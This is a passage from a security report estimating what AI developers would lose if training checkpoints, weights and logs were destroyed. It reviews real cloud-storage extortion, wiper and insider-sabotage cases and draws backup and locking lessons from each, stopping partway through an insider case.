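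The 10% is only an illustration. The calculation also counts lost revenue, not lost profit, and the company would save the large computing costs of serving the new model during the delay. Some customers would wait for the new model, and the company would keep earning money from the old one. But customers who move to a competitor during the delay may never come back.

A developer can shorten the delay by using more GPUs. Twice as many would finish the same work in about half the time, for roughly the same computing bill. But the developer would have to find the extra GPUs during a shortage or take them from its other projects, which would delay those too.

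This uncertainty affects how a company should respond to a ransom demand. Two managers could agree on the cost of repeating the run and still disagree by hundreds of millions of dollars about the value of a working decryption key. An attacker doesn't need to calculate either figure to set a deadline and wait for the company to worry about the delay.

### The same loss in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours to train Grok 4 in 2025, at a cost of about $490 million. That is eight times the computing time used for Llama 3 405B. Epoch based the estimate largely on vague public statements by xAI, so it could be off by a fair amount. A second estimate, based on hardware and electricity costs, also came to $490 million, but it uses the same estimate of computing time.

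The cost of losing recent checkpoints grows with the size of the cluster. According to Mezha, xAI's Colossus supercomputer has more than 200,000 GPUs. Repeating a lost week of training on 200,000 H100s would cost $67 million at $2 per GPU-hour, slightly more than the entire Llama run. A backup schedule that seemed reasonable for a 2024 model could therefore be far too slow for a newer one.

Any figure for 2026 has to be extrapolated because Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Epoch finds that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Costs have grown more slowly because newer chips do more work for the same money. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that costs at rental prices grew about 2.6-fold a year. One more year at that rate would raise the cost of a run like Grok 4 to about $1.3 billion.

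That is probably near the top of the plausible range. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. A reasonable guess is therefore that losing every checkpoint of a leading 2026 model would cost $500 million to $1.3 billion in computing alone.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Some of this pays for serving customers, and the share that goes to experiments is unknown. If that share were only a tenth, the experiments would cost $5 billion, more than OpenAI spent on all research computing outside final training runs in 2024. One year's logs could then be worth several times as much as any single model's weights, even if losing them meant repeating only some of the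 work.

### Why released weights are hard to destroy

All these estimates assume that the attacker destroys every copy of a file. This is difficult for the weights of a released model. A model can answer users only if an inference server, a machine that runs the finished model, has loaded its weights. NVIDIA says that Llama 3.1 405B fits in one server with eight of its H200 GPUs. A company that serves many users needs many servers or groups of servers, and each server or group holds a complete copy. The company makes these copies for speed and capacity, but they also serve as backups.

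Some of the copies are on disk as well as in memory. Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, publishes instructions for running Llama 3.1 405B that store the files in a folder on the host machine, where they stay after the program stops. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the model, so other organisations also have copies that an attacker on Meta's network could not reach.

A company that keeps its weights secret has fewer copies of them, but some may be outside its control. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft licenses OpenAI's models and runs them in its own products. If OpenAI lost its storage, Microsoft might still have working versions of the released models. But in 2024 OpenAI trained its models in Microsoft's data centres, so Microsoft's copies may not have been fully independent of OpenAI's.

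An inference copy is useful in an emergency only if engineers protect it. Some servers hold the weights only in memory and fetch them from central storage each time they start. After an attack on that storage, restarting such a server would erase a good copy that it could not reload. The usual response to a break-in is to isolate and rebuild machines, but engineers should save the weights from at least one running server before shutting the others down.

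The recovered copy will also be incomplete. It will lack the optimizer state, which is not used to answer questions, so further training will be unstable at first. Companies often compress weights before serving them, which permanently removes some precision. The copy is also normally the finished model, and a developer who wants to build a different product may need the version from before the later training.

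Unreleased checkpoints have much less of this accidental protection. During the main run, the model may exist only in the training machines' memory and storage. Copies start to spread when later training begins. Meta, for example, ran several versions of Llama after each round of this training so that people could compare their answers. Losing every checkpoint is therefore most damaging near the end of the main run, when the developer has spent most of the money and no inference server has a copy yet.

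Curated datasets and experiment logs are never copied to inference servers, so releasing the model does not back them up. Engineers may have parts of both on their own machines, but rarely everything. Logs and configurations usually take far less storage to back up than a series of 5.7-terabyte checkpoints. Deciding how many copies of the weights to keep is harder, because a thief who steals any one of them can run the model.

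## Three extortion campaigns inside cloud storage

ENCFORGE normally cannot reach checkpoints in object storage, a cloud service that holds files as named objects in containers. But an attacker doesn't need malware to damage files there. Anyone with the right password or access key can read, overwrite or delete them by sending requests over the internet, which the provider's computers carry out.

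Three criminal campaigns in 2024 and 2025 worked this way. None of their known victims lost an AI model, so the implications for checkpoints have to be inferred from how the storage works.

### Snowflake: old passwords and a threat to publish

Snowflake runs data warehouses, which are cloud databases where companies collect large tables for analysis. In 2024 a small group logged in to many customers' warehouses with genuine usernames and passwords, copied the data and threatened to publish it. The cybercrime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2026) says the group extorted or tried to extort Ticketmaster, LendingTree and Neiman Marcus, among other companies.

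The passwords came from infostealers, malware that collects saved logins from infected computers. The security firm Mandiant investigated the thefts alongside Snowflake and traced every incident it handled to this source. The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026) summarises its findings. Some of the passwords had been stolen as early as November 2020 and still worked. Credentials for at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had already been exposed. The accounts didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone, and the customers had no allow lists, which accept logins only from approved network addresses. The group didn't need to exploit a flaw in Snowflake's platform.

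Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that they might be exposed, TechTarget reported at the time. Prosecutors now use the same number for customers the group actually broke into. The U.S. Justice Department's August 2026 press release, *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*, gives "at least 165" but also quotes an official who puts it at over 150. The number of victims is therefore less certain than it seems from the repeated use of 165.

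The group collected more than $2.5 million in ransoms. Its victims lost more than $9.5 million, not counting the losses of their own customers.

The best-documented payment is the one attributed to AT&T, the US telephone company. The thieves had copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers over six months of 2022. According to The Record's *AT&T reportedly paid ransom for deletion of stolen call logs*, a hacker told WIRED and Bloomberg that AT&T had paid him about $370,000, and he gave them a Bitcoin address and a video of the data being deleted. AT&T declined to comment. Silicon UK's *AT&T ‘Paid Hacker $300,000’ To Delete Stolen Data* adds that he first asked for $1 million and that a security researcher acted as an intermediary.

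Some independent evidence supports this. SoS-VO's *AT&T Paid a Hacker $370,000 to Delete Stolen Phone Records* reports that WIRED found a transfer of 5.7 bitcoin on 17 May 2024, and that an investigator at the tracing firm TRM Labs confirmed it. The public record of Bitcoin transfers shows the transfer but doesn't identify the payer, so AT&T's payment is likely but unconfirmed.

If AT&T did pay to have the stolen data deleted, a copy may still have survived. Canadian police arrested a member of the group, Connor Moucka, more than five months after the transfer. KrebsOnSecurity reports that immediately afterwards his accomplice, Cameron Wagenius, posted what he claimed were AT&T call logs for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. If the logs were genuine and came from the same theft, at least one copy had survived. The video could not have ruled this out, because it could only show the deletion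 of one copy.

Both men pleaded guilty. Wagenius was sentenced to 70 months (Markovic, 2026, *Ex-US soldier gets 70 months for role in AT&T, Snowflake data thefts*), and a court is due to sentence Moucka on 27 October 2026. The U.S. Justice Department says Moucka made a second round of threats against at least one victim, but does not name the victim.

A developer's data warehouse is more likely to hold training data, human judgements and usage records than checkpoints. But a stolen credential can open object storage just as easily, and the size of checkpoint files would not have stopped this group, which downloaded terabytes from its victims. The weights of Llama 3 405B take up 810 gigabytes. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a network, would not have helped if it covered only the developer's own network, because the data left from Snowflake's.

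A developer negotiating over stolen weights would also have to consider how many people hold them. Paying one member of a group does not bind the others, and any of them could prove they still had a copy by publishing a small piece of the model.

Snowflake responded by slowly phasing in stronger login requirements. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* set a deadline of January 2026 for everyone using the web interface with a password to add a second factor, but existing users could still connect through other analysis tools with a password alone. The last stage, scheduled for August to October 2026, would end those password-only connections more than two years after the thefts. Trial accounts and "reader" accounts remain exempt.

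The same plan also covers logins by programs, which matter more for AI training and can't rely on someone typing in a code from a phone. Snowflake is banning passwords for programs and offering them ways to log in without a stored secret. A training job that saves checkpoints around the clock needs something similar, because otherwise its credentials are likely to sit in a configuration file for months, where an intruder can find them.

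### Codefinger: encryption with a key Amazon does not keep

*Abusing AWS Native Services* (Halcyon, January 2025) describes how an attacker encrypted files in Amazon S3, the object storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), without exploiting any flaw in S3. Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection, calls the attacker Codefinger.

Codefinger started with leaked or published AWS access keys and looked for ones with permission to read and write objects. A training job needs the same two permissions to load and save checkpoints, so a key leaked from a training script could be enough for the same attack.

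S3 normally encrypts files with keys that Amazon manages, and decrypts them automatically for any user with permission. Since 2014 it has also offered server-side encryption with customer-provided keys, or SSE-C, for customers who want to keep control of their keys. It works like this:

1. The customer generates a 256-bit key and sends it to Amazon along with the file.
2. Amazon encrypts the file and discards the key. It keeps only a check value, called an HMAC, calculated from the key.
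3. To read the file, the customer sends the key again. Amazon recalculates the check value and decrypts the file if the two match.

If Amazon kept the key, anyone who gained control of its systems could read the files, which the feature is meant to prevent. Amazon can use the check value to recognise the right key but can't work out the key from it, because the calculation can't be reversed and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, far too many to try.

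Codefinger generated its own key and used it to encrypt the victim's files through SSE-C. It then set a rule that would delete the files within seven days. It left a note in each folder, with a Bitcoin address and a warning that any change to the account's permissions would end negotiations.

This is simpler than the hybrid encryption described earlier because Codefinger needed no public key. It kept its single key on its own computer and sent it only to Amazon, which discarded it.

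The size of a checkpoint would offer little protection here either, because S3 can copy a file within Amazon's network and encrypt the copy with a new key. An attacker doesn't have to download 5.7 terabytes and upload them again. Halcyon does not say whether Codefinger worked this way, but if it did, an egress limit would not have slowed the attack.

### How versioning can save the data

Halcyon says there is no known way to recover the data without paying, which is true of the encrypted files themselves, but a victim may have earlier copies. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's alert *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025), published ten days later, says victims could restore their data if they had turned on versioning.

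With versioning, saving a file under an existing name adds a new version and keeps the old one. Codefinger's encrypted copy becomes the latest version, but the original is still encrypted with a key that Amazon manages, so the victim can restore it without the attacker's key.

This works only while the old version exists. Permission to write files does not normally include permission to delete old versions, but a deletion rule can remove them too. Codefinger could evidently set deletion rules, because its seven-day deadline depended on one. A victim with versioning should first cut off the attacker's access and cancel the rule, despite the warning in the ransom note.

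Versioning is also expensive for checkpoints. Training software often deletes old checkpoints to make room for new ones, but with versioning on, the deleted files remain in storage. A developer that saved a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint every five minutes would accumulate about 1.6 petabytes a day, enough to fill storage the size of Meta's 240 petabytes in less than five months.

The obvious solution is a rule that discards old versions after a few days, but the developer must then notice an attack within that time. It would probably notice damage to the latest checkpoint quickly, since a large training run crashes often and has to reload it. An older checkpoint might go unopened for weeks, and by then the rule could have deleted the only good version. Keeping fewer checkpoints for longer would be safer than keeping all of them for a few days.

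### Amazon's change of default

Halcyon knew of two victims, neither of them a customer, and does not say whether either paid. It warned that the method could spread and become a systemic threat. Two cases are weak evidence for that, and the warning comes from a company that sells a defence, but the method was easy enough to copy that Amazon had good reason to restrict it.

Amazon turned SSE-C off by default in April 2026, 15 months after Halcyon's report. AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026) announces the change for new buckets, S3's containers for files. Amazon also turned SSE-C off for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted with it. S3 now rejects any attempt to save or copy a file into these buckets with SSE-C.

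In a bucket with the new setting, an attacker who can only read and write files can no longer do what Codefinger did. But an administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's permissions, can turn SSE-C back on. AWS's *Default SSE-C setting for new buckets FAQ* names the one permission required to do this, which a training job does not need.

The exception for existing users leaves a larger gap. If any bucket in an account contained a file encrypted with SSE-C, Amazon left every existing bucket in that account unchanged. A developer's checkpoints could therefore be exposed because of one forgotten file from an old project, or because the developer kept files encrypted in a past Codefinger attack in the hope of recovering them. The default also doesn't apply in Amazon's Bahrain and United Arab Emirates regions. A developer should check the setting on each bucket that holds checkpoints.

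### Storm-0501: from a company network to its cloud

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that attacked US school districts with ordinary ransomware in 2021 and later targeted healthcare. In August 2025, Microsoft described how the group had copied and destroyed a large company's cloud data without using a ransomware program.

The company had more than one account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and several subsidiaries, each with its own internal network. Microsoft's report begins after the attackers had gained administrator control of one internal network. They then used the servers that copy staff accounts and passwords from the internal networks to Azure so that employees can use one login for both.

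The attackers tried to log in to Azure as several senior administrators, apparently with valid passwords, but the company's second-factor check and other login rules stopped them. They then moved to another subsidiary's network and found a server connected to a different Azure account. One administrator login there had been set up for a program, and nobody had registered a second factor for it.

The attackers reset this account's password on the internal network, and the server copied the new password to Azure, as designed. When they logged in, Azure prompted them to register a second factor, so they registered their own. Azure still accepted administrators only from certain company machines, so the attackers moved from machine to machine until they found one that qualified.

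The attackers now had full control of that Azure account. They made themselves owners of all its resources and added a back door that let them log in as almost any user, so changing the stolen password would not have kept them out. They then looked for valuable data and backups, and for the settings that protected both. After opening the storage to the internet, they copied the data to their own servers.

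The attackers then deleted disk snapshots, virtual machine restore points, and backups held in Azure's recovery service. Above all, they deleted storage accounts, which in Azure are large units that can hold many containers of files. These are ordinary administrative actions that an employee with the same permissions could also take. Keeping checkpoints in one storage account and backups in another would not help a developer if one administrator could delete both.

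The attackers made their demand through Microsoft Teams, using an employee's account. Microsoft does not name the company or say whether it paid.

Copying the data before deleting it gave the group two kinds of leverage, since it could threaten to publish the data and might also hold the only copy left. With model artifacts, an attacker might delete more than it copied, because copying takes longer as the data grows, while deleting a storage account takes about the same effort whether it holds a gigabyte or a petabyte. A thief in a hurry might copy only the 810 gigabytes of weights and then delete the full 5.7-terabyte checkpoints. A developer that bought back the stolen files would then get a working model without its optimizer state.

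### Why the attempt to encrypt the rest was weak

Some deletions failed because of resource locks, which prevent users from accidentally deleting or changing a resource, and immutability policies, Azure's version of immutable storage. The attackers removed multiple locks and policies and continued deleting. They tried to encrypt the files that the remaining policies still protected.

Unlike Codefinger, it used a key stored in Azure. It created a key vault, a service that holds encryption keys, and told Azure to encrypt the remaining files with a new key from that vault. Azure still decrypted the files for anyone with permission to read them, so the attackers deleted the key to lock the company out.

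Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, under a feature called soft deletion, and the customer can restore them during that time. The company could therefore have recovered its files without paying if it regained control of its account and noticed the missing key in time. Codefinger's victims could not do this because Amazon had never stored the key.

Microsoft does not explain how the group could encrypt files that an immutability policy protected from being overwritten. Cloud services often encrypt each file with one key and then encrypt that key with another, so Azure may have changed only the outer key without rewriting the stored files.

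An administrator may be able to purge a soft-deleted key, destroying it before the 90 days are up. Microsoft therefore recommends purge protection, a setting that prevents anyone from purging a key until the full period has passed.

This setting matters most for the developer's own keys. If a developer encrypted all its checkpoints with one key that it manages itself, an intruder who destroyed that key would make every checkpoint unreadable without touching any of them. Backups encrypted with the same key would also be unreadable, even in storage that nobody can alter.

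### Immutability with and without an override

Microsoft also doesn't explain why the attackers could remove some immutability policies and not others. The most likely reason is that the victim company had locked only some of them. Azure lets an administrator delete an unlocked policy, but nobody can remove a locked one or shorten its term. One of the searches Microsoft recommends to customers looks for storage that is "Immutable and Locked", which suggests that Microsoft considers the difference important.

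Amazon's equivalent, Object Lock, has two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete protected files. In compliance mode, not even the account's owner can delete them before the set date. The Singaporean alert recommends Object Lock for backups but doesn't mention the modes, so a developer could follow its advice and still choose governance mode, which an intruder with that permission can override.

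| Protection | What it does | Who can defeat it early |
|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Keeps the old copy when someone overwrites or deletes a file | Anyone who can delete old versions or set deletion rules |
| Soft deletion | Keeps a deleted item for a set time | Anyone who can purge deleted items, unless purge protection is on |
| Resource lock | Blocks deletion of a cloud resource | An administrator who can remove locks |
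| Immutability with an override | Blocks changes and deletion until a set date | An administrator with the right permission |
| Immutability without an override | Blocks changes and deletion until a set date | No user of the storage |

A lock with an override is still useful. It would stop an attacker who had only a training job's key, or an engineer who tried to delete the wrong folder. It also lets the developer undo its own mistakes, such as locking petabytes of temporary checkpoints for ten years, which it would otherwise have to pay to store. But Storm-0501 had an administrator's permissions, and only a lock without an override is reliable against an attacker like that.

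Even in compliance mode, a locked file can be deleted early by closing the whole AWS account, according to Amazon's documentation. A lock would also preserve a checkpoint that an attacker had already tampered with.

Immutability doesn't keep weights secret, because an intruder can still read a locked file. A developer that discovers an intruder in its storage can cut off their access but can't delete the locked weights, so it has to guard that copy until the expiry date it set for the lock.

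## NotPetya and destruction that spreads by itself

Unlike Storm-0501, whose members moved through their victim's networks by logging in manually, NotPetya spread from computer to computer on its own after its release on 27 June 2017. It displayed a ransom note on each one, but its operators could not restore the files of anyone who paid.

### From a tax program to the whole network

The attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to file their taxes. According to Lawfare's summary of a US indictment, copies of M.E.Doc regularly checked a central server for updates, and hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, added malicious code to the update files on three dates in April, May and June. The code gave them the infected computers' usernames and the tax numbers of the companies that owned the computers. On 27 June they used a final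 update to deliver NotPetya.

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study of the attack's effect on supply chains, describes how NotPetya spread between computers. It combined two existing tools. EternalBlue, which the US National Security Agency had developed and a hacking group had leaked in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz collected administrators' passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but NotPetya needed only one unpatched computer. It could take an administrator's password from that computer and use it to log in to patched ones.

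NotPetya is named after Petya, a 2016 ransomware program that encrypted the index a Windows disk uses to find its files. NotPetya looked like a new version of Petya, but it was a wiper because its developers had not designed it to keep track of the decryption keys.

Some of the data may still have been recoverable. Adam Banks, who led the response at the shipping company Maersk, said in 2025 that Microsoft had broken the encryption, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. But Microsoft would have had to decrypt each computer separately, and Maersk had 65,000 user devices, so Banks chose to rebuild them.

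### Who did it and what it cost

The British and US governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, as Fortune (2018) reported. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU's Unit 74455, including four accused of developing parts of the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* notes that the charges are only accusations.

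According to the indictment, three victims together lost nearly $1 billion. One was Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania hospital group that lost access to critical clinical systems for about a week. The others were a large US drug company and the FedEx subsidiary TNT Express.

Companies' own loss figures depend heavily on what they count. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2023) reports the loss that the drug company Merck claimed in its lawsuit against its insurers, while Shipping Position quotes Maersk's annual results.

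| Company | Stated loss | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FedEx | $400 million | Lost revenue at TNT Express and the cost of restoring its systems |
| Maersk | $250 million to $300 million | The company's estimate of the effect on its 2017 profit |
| Maersk | $700 million | Banks's figure for the attack and recovery, without lost revenue |
| Merck | $670 million | Lost sales, manufacturing costs and repairs in 2017 |
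| Merck | More than $1.4 billion | Losses claimed in the insurance lawsuit |

Merck had a financial reason to count its losses broadly in its lawsuit, and its smaller figure covers only one year. The gap between Maersk's figures is harder to explain, because Banks's total is more than twice as high even though it leaves out lost revenue. He may have included later rebuilding work that the company did not report as a loss.

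NotPetya is usually said to have caused $10 billion in damage, a figure generally attributed to the White House, which has not published a breakdown. A study by Crosignani and colleagues allows a rough check. The eight listed companies in the study reported losses of about $1.8 billion, and it conservatively estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits. The sum, $9.1 billion, makes $10 billion plausible. It leaves out Ukrainian organisations, hospitals and private companies, though competitors probably gained some of the profits that the customers lost.

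The study also found that affected customers were more likely to replace the supplier that NotPetya had hit. This supports the earlier concern that an AI developer's customers might leave during a long delay and not come back.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

A company's Windows network depends on Active Directory, a database of its users, passwords and permissions. Servers called domain controllers each hold a copy and pass every change to the others, so if one breaks, another can take over. The software company Quest says Maersk had 150 domain controllers and that NotPetya disabled all but one.

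Maersk could not react in time. Andrew Powell, who joined as head of security in 2018, said NotPetya did most of the damage within seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Maersk ordered staff to shut down the network, but that took six to eight hours. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked.

Maersk had backups, and NotPetya had not infected its Linux machines, mainframes or storage network, but the index of the backups was on an infected Windows server. Maersk was also without its directory, the record of users and permissions it needed to restart the network.

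The last domain controller survived because a power cut had taken it offline. Many retellings place it in Ghana. BTW Media traces that version to a journalist's reconstruction, not an official forensic report. Banks and Powell both place it in Lagos, Nigeria. Their account is probably more reliable, although Powell joined a year after the attack and Banks spoke eight years after it.

The local administrator removed the hard drive, and Maersk sent its corporate jet to collect him and the drive. Restoring the directory took nine days, which Powell considers far too slow. He recommends aiming for 24 hours, because a company can't repair anything else until it has its directory back. Banks estimates that the drive saved as much as four weeks.

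Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. In August 2017, its chief executive told investors that business had returned to normal after two weeks and that the company had lost no data (Los Angeles Times, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations*, 2017). Banks says Maersk took three months to get fully back online. Both may be right, because employees used manual workarounds to keep goods moving long before all the systems were restored.

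### Copies that synchronise

Maersk's domain controllers held copies of the same data, so the company was well protected if one server broke. The copies offered little protection against malware because the network connections that kept them up to date also let NotPetya reach them.

Synchronisation can destroy a copy that the attacker never reaches. Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints in one storage system and uses software to mirror changes to a second. If an intruder encrypts a checkpoint in the first system, the software may replace the good copy in the second with the encrypted one. If the software also mirrors deletions, deleting the original deletes the copy too.

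Powell concludes in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* that "there is no such thing as online backup any more". This is true of any copy that can be changed with an ordinary administrator's password, but it goes slightly too far as a general claim, since the immutable storage described in the previous section can stay online and still resist changes by an administrator.

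A disconnected copy falls out of date. The power cut in Lagos lasted 48 hours, so the directory on that drive could have been up to two days old. A company's list of users changes little in that time, but a training run changes much more. Repeating two days of work on a cluster the size of Meta's would cost about $1.6 million at the rental price used earlier, far less than repeating the whole run.

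AI developers could also lose an index, as Maersk did. Theirs is often a database that records which run produced each checkpoint and with which settings. If the only copy is on the cluster and an attack wipes it, engineers could recover thousands of files and struggle to tell which ones belong together. The backup therefore needs its own copy of the database, and engineers need a way to open it without the company's normal login system.

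### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck had "all-risk" property insurance, which covers any cause of damage that the policy does not exclude. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded damage from hostile or warlike action by a government, in peace or war. They argued that this exclusion applied if the Russian state had released NotPetya.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in a decision made public in January 2022. According to Crowell & Moring, he reasoned that the war exclusion did not mention cyberattacks, so it covered only traditional, physical warfare. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action (Carrier Management, 2023). Sims (2023), in *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack*, reports that eight insurers were still disputing $699,475,000, and that the court thought their argument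 stretched the word "hostile" to its outer limit.

The US government had charged military officers with the attack, but under the ruling, soldiers' involvement was not enough to make it a military action as the policy used the term. The ruling therefore did not depend on doubts about who was responsible.

New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the insurers' appeal, but Merck settled with them in January 2024, just before the hearing. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The appeals court's ruling stands, but the state's highest court never decided whether the war exclusion applied.

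Merck's victory offers an AI developer only limited reassurance, because both courts were interpreting old policy wording and an insurer can write a new exclusion that names cyberattacks by states. Under such a policy, the victim could lose its cover if a government publicly attributed the attack to a state, even if the attackers had left a ransom note to make it look like ordinary crime.

### Worms that steal first and delete later

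Recent worms, programs that spread copies of themselves, have targeted software developers directly. Shai-Hulud 2.0 appeared in November 2025 in npm, a public library of JavaScript packages that programmers download and use in their own software. The worm infected about 640 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New 'Shai-Hulud' Supply Chain Attack*.

When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and keys, including those for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It published them on GitHub and infected other packages the programmer maintained. A related worm campaign led to the theft of code from the AI developer Mistral AI in 2026.

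Shai-Hulud 2.0 also had a destructive fallback. ITPro reports that if the worm could not log in or establish itself on the machine, it tried to delete every file in the user's home folder that the user owned and could change. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes the fallback, and NCSC New Zealand's alert *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) confirms that the worm carried destructive code. These are good sources for what the worm could do, but they do not show how many people lost files.

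The fallback makes an infection awkward to stop, because blocking the worm's connections or revoking the passwords it stole might trigger the deletion on a machine where the worm is still starting up. It would be safer for the security team to shut the machine down first.

CanisterWorm, released in March 2026, is closer to what an AI developer should fear. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) attributes it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had been stealing credentials from poorly secured cloud systems and extorting the owners. The worm wiped machines set to Iran's time zone or to Farsi. ThaiCERT's *New "CanisterWorm" Malware Targets Kubernetes via npm, Deploys Kamikaze Wiper* (2026) says it spread by stealing login tokens and SSH keys, the files that administrators use to log in to Linux servers.

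CanisterWorm could also attack Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. Administrators use a Kubernetes feature called a DaemonSet to run the same program on every server, for instance to collect logs. Aikido, a security company, found that on Iranian systems the worm used a DaemonSet to wipe every server in the group. Elsewhere it used a DaemonSet to install a back door on every server.

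The wiper may have done little harm. *TeamPCP Deploys Iran-Targeted Wiper Through Kubernetes and ICP Canisters*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reports, says it was short-lived and that nobody has confirmed any real damage. But an attacker needs to add very little code to turn a theft into a wipe, since the country check alone decided whether the malware stole from a server or wiped it.

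### Stryker: a wipe without malware

On 11 March 2026 a cyberattack stopped manufacturing, ordering and shipping at Stryker, a US maker of medical devices. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, claimed responsibility. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported the same day that neither the company nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed the group's involvement.

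Stryker told the US financial regulator that the attack involved no ransomware or malware, according to The Record. Several experts told the outlet that the attackers had probably used Microsoft Intune, which lets companies manage employees' laptops and phones from one place and erase them remotely. Cybersecurity Dive states as fact that the attackers used Intune, but the security company SOCRadar says Stryker had not confirmed the full sequence.

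The number of erased devices is also uncertain. SOCRadar cites an unnamed source who told the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports that Handala claimed more than 200,000, but the group had reason to exaggerate.

Stryker had fully restored its operations by 10 April, according to *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack, no material impact expected* (Whooley, 2026). The company had not expected a material effect on its forecast for the year, but it later reported one on its first-quarter earnings.

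Antivirus software is little help against such an attack, because the erase command comes from a tool already authorized to control every device. It would work better to limit how many devices one administrator can erase in an hour, or to require a second administrator to approve a mass wipe.

### How much of this applies to a training cluster

The attackers wrote NotPetya for Windows, so it would do little to a typical training cluster, which runs on Linux. Maersk's Linux machines escaped for the same reason. But CanisterWorm shows that criminals now write wipers for Linux servers as well. A cluster's servers are also nearly identical, so a program that works on one will probably work on all of them.

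The risk from shared credentials carries over most directly to AI training. A training job on 16,384 GPUs occupies about 2,000 servers if each holds eight, and every server needs access to the same data and checkpoints. Engineers often use one account for the whole job, so a worm that steals that account's key from a single server or an engineer's laptop doesn't need to break into the other servers. If the account also owns the checkpoints and they are stored in its home folder, even a fallback like Shai-Hulud's, which deletes only the current user's files, could erase them all.

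The damage would depend mainly on how the servers reach their storage. A server's own disks usually hold software and temporary copies, which engineers can replace in days. But many clusters also mount shared storage as an ordinary folder on every server, so a program that deletes all the folders on a server could delete the shared files too. Checkpoints in object storage are safer from this kind of wiper, as they were from ENCFORGE, unless the worm also steals cloud keys.

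Wiping the servers would also destroy any checkpoints held only in memory, such as the recent updates that Han and colleagues' system keeps on neighbouring machines. According to Particle.news, CanisterWorm's wiper restarts each server after deleting its files. If every server restarts at about the same time, no machine will still have a copy of those updates.

The tools that manage the cluster are the other serious weakness. The Record notes that Intune can manage Linux devices, but a training cluster is more likely to use Kubernetes or another program that assigns work to servers. An intruder who controls that program can send a destructive job to every server the same way an engineer sends a training job. Developers can reduce the risk by giving training jobs read-only access to datasets and preventing the account that saves checkpoints from deleting old ones.

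No AI developer has publicly reported losing a training cluster to a self-spreading wiper. Clusters are often harder to reach from the internet than the office computers at Maersk and Stryker, which lowers the risk. But NotPetya arrived in a software update that its victims installed, and AI developers also depend on software that outsiders maintain. One infected package on an engineer's laptop could expose the credentials for a cluster that accepts no connections from the internet.

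## Insiders who deleted their employers' cloud systems

A company gives its employees the passwords or keys that a worm would have to steal before it could delete anything in the company's cloud. In three prosecuted cases, engineers who had left their jobs deleted servers or databases using access that their employers had failed to remove. None of them demanded money, so the victims could not pay to recover what they had lost and had to restore or rebuild it.

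### Cisco: a key that still worked after five months

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco in about April 2018. On 24 September he got into Cisco's systems on AWS and deleted 456 virtual machines that ran WebEx Teams, a video meeting and messaging program. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network*, more than 16,000 accounts shut down for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on staff time and refunded more than $1 million to customers.

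The Justice Department does not say which credential still worked, but ITPro's *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* reports that Ramesh used his AWS key. Such keys can work separately from staff logins, so an employer can close a departing employee's account and overlook the key. Ramesh ran the deletion code from his account on Google's cloud, so he didn't need a Cisco computer.

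He pleaded guilty to accessing the system without authorization and recklessly causing damage. He admitted ignoring a substantial risk of harm, but not intending it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Cisco Engineer Gets Two Years for $2.4M WebEx Attack* notes that the court documents do not explain his motive. In December 2020 a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a $15,000 fine.

### NCS: 20 logins in three months

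NCS, an IT company in Singapore, dismissed Kandula Nagaraju in October 2022 for poor performance, the Australian magazine Information Age reports. His last day was 16 November. He had worked on a team of 20 that managed about 180 virtual servers, which NCS used to test software before launch.

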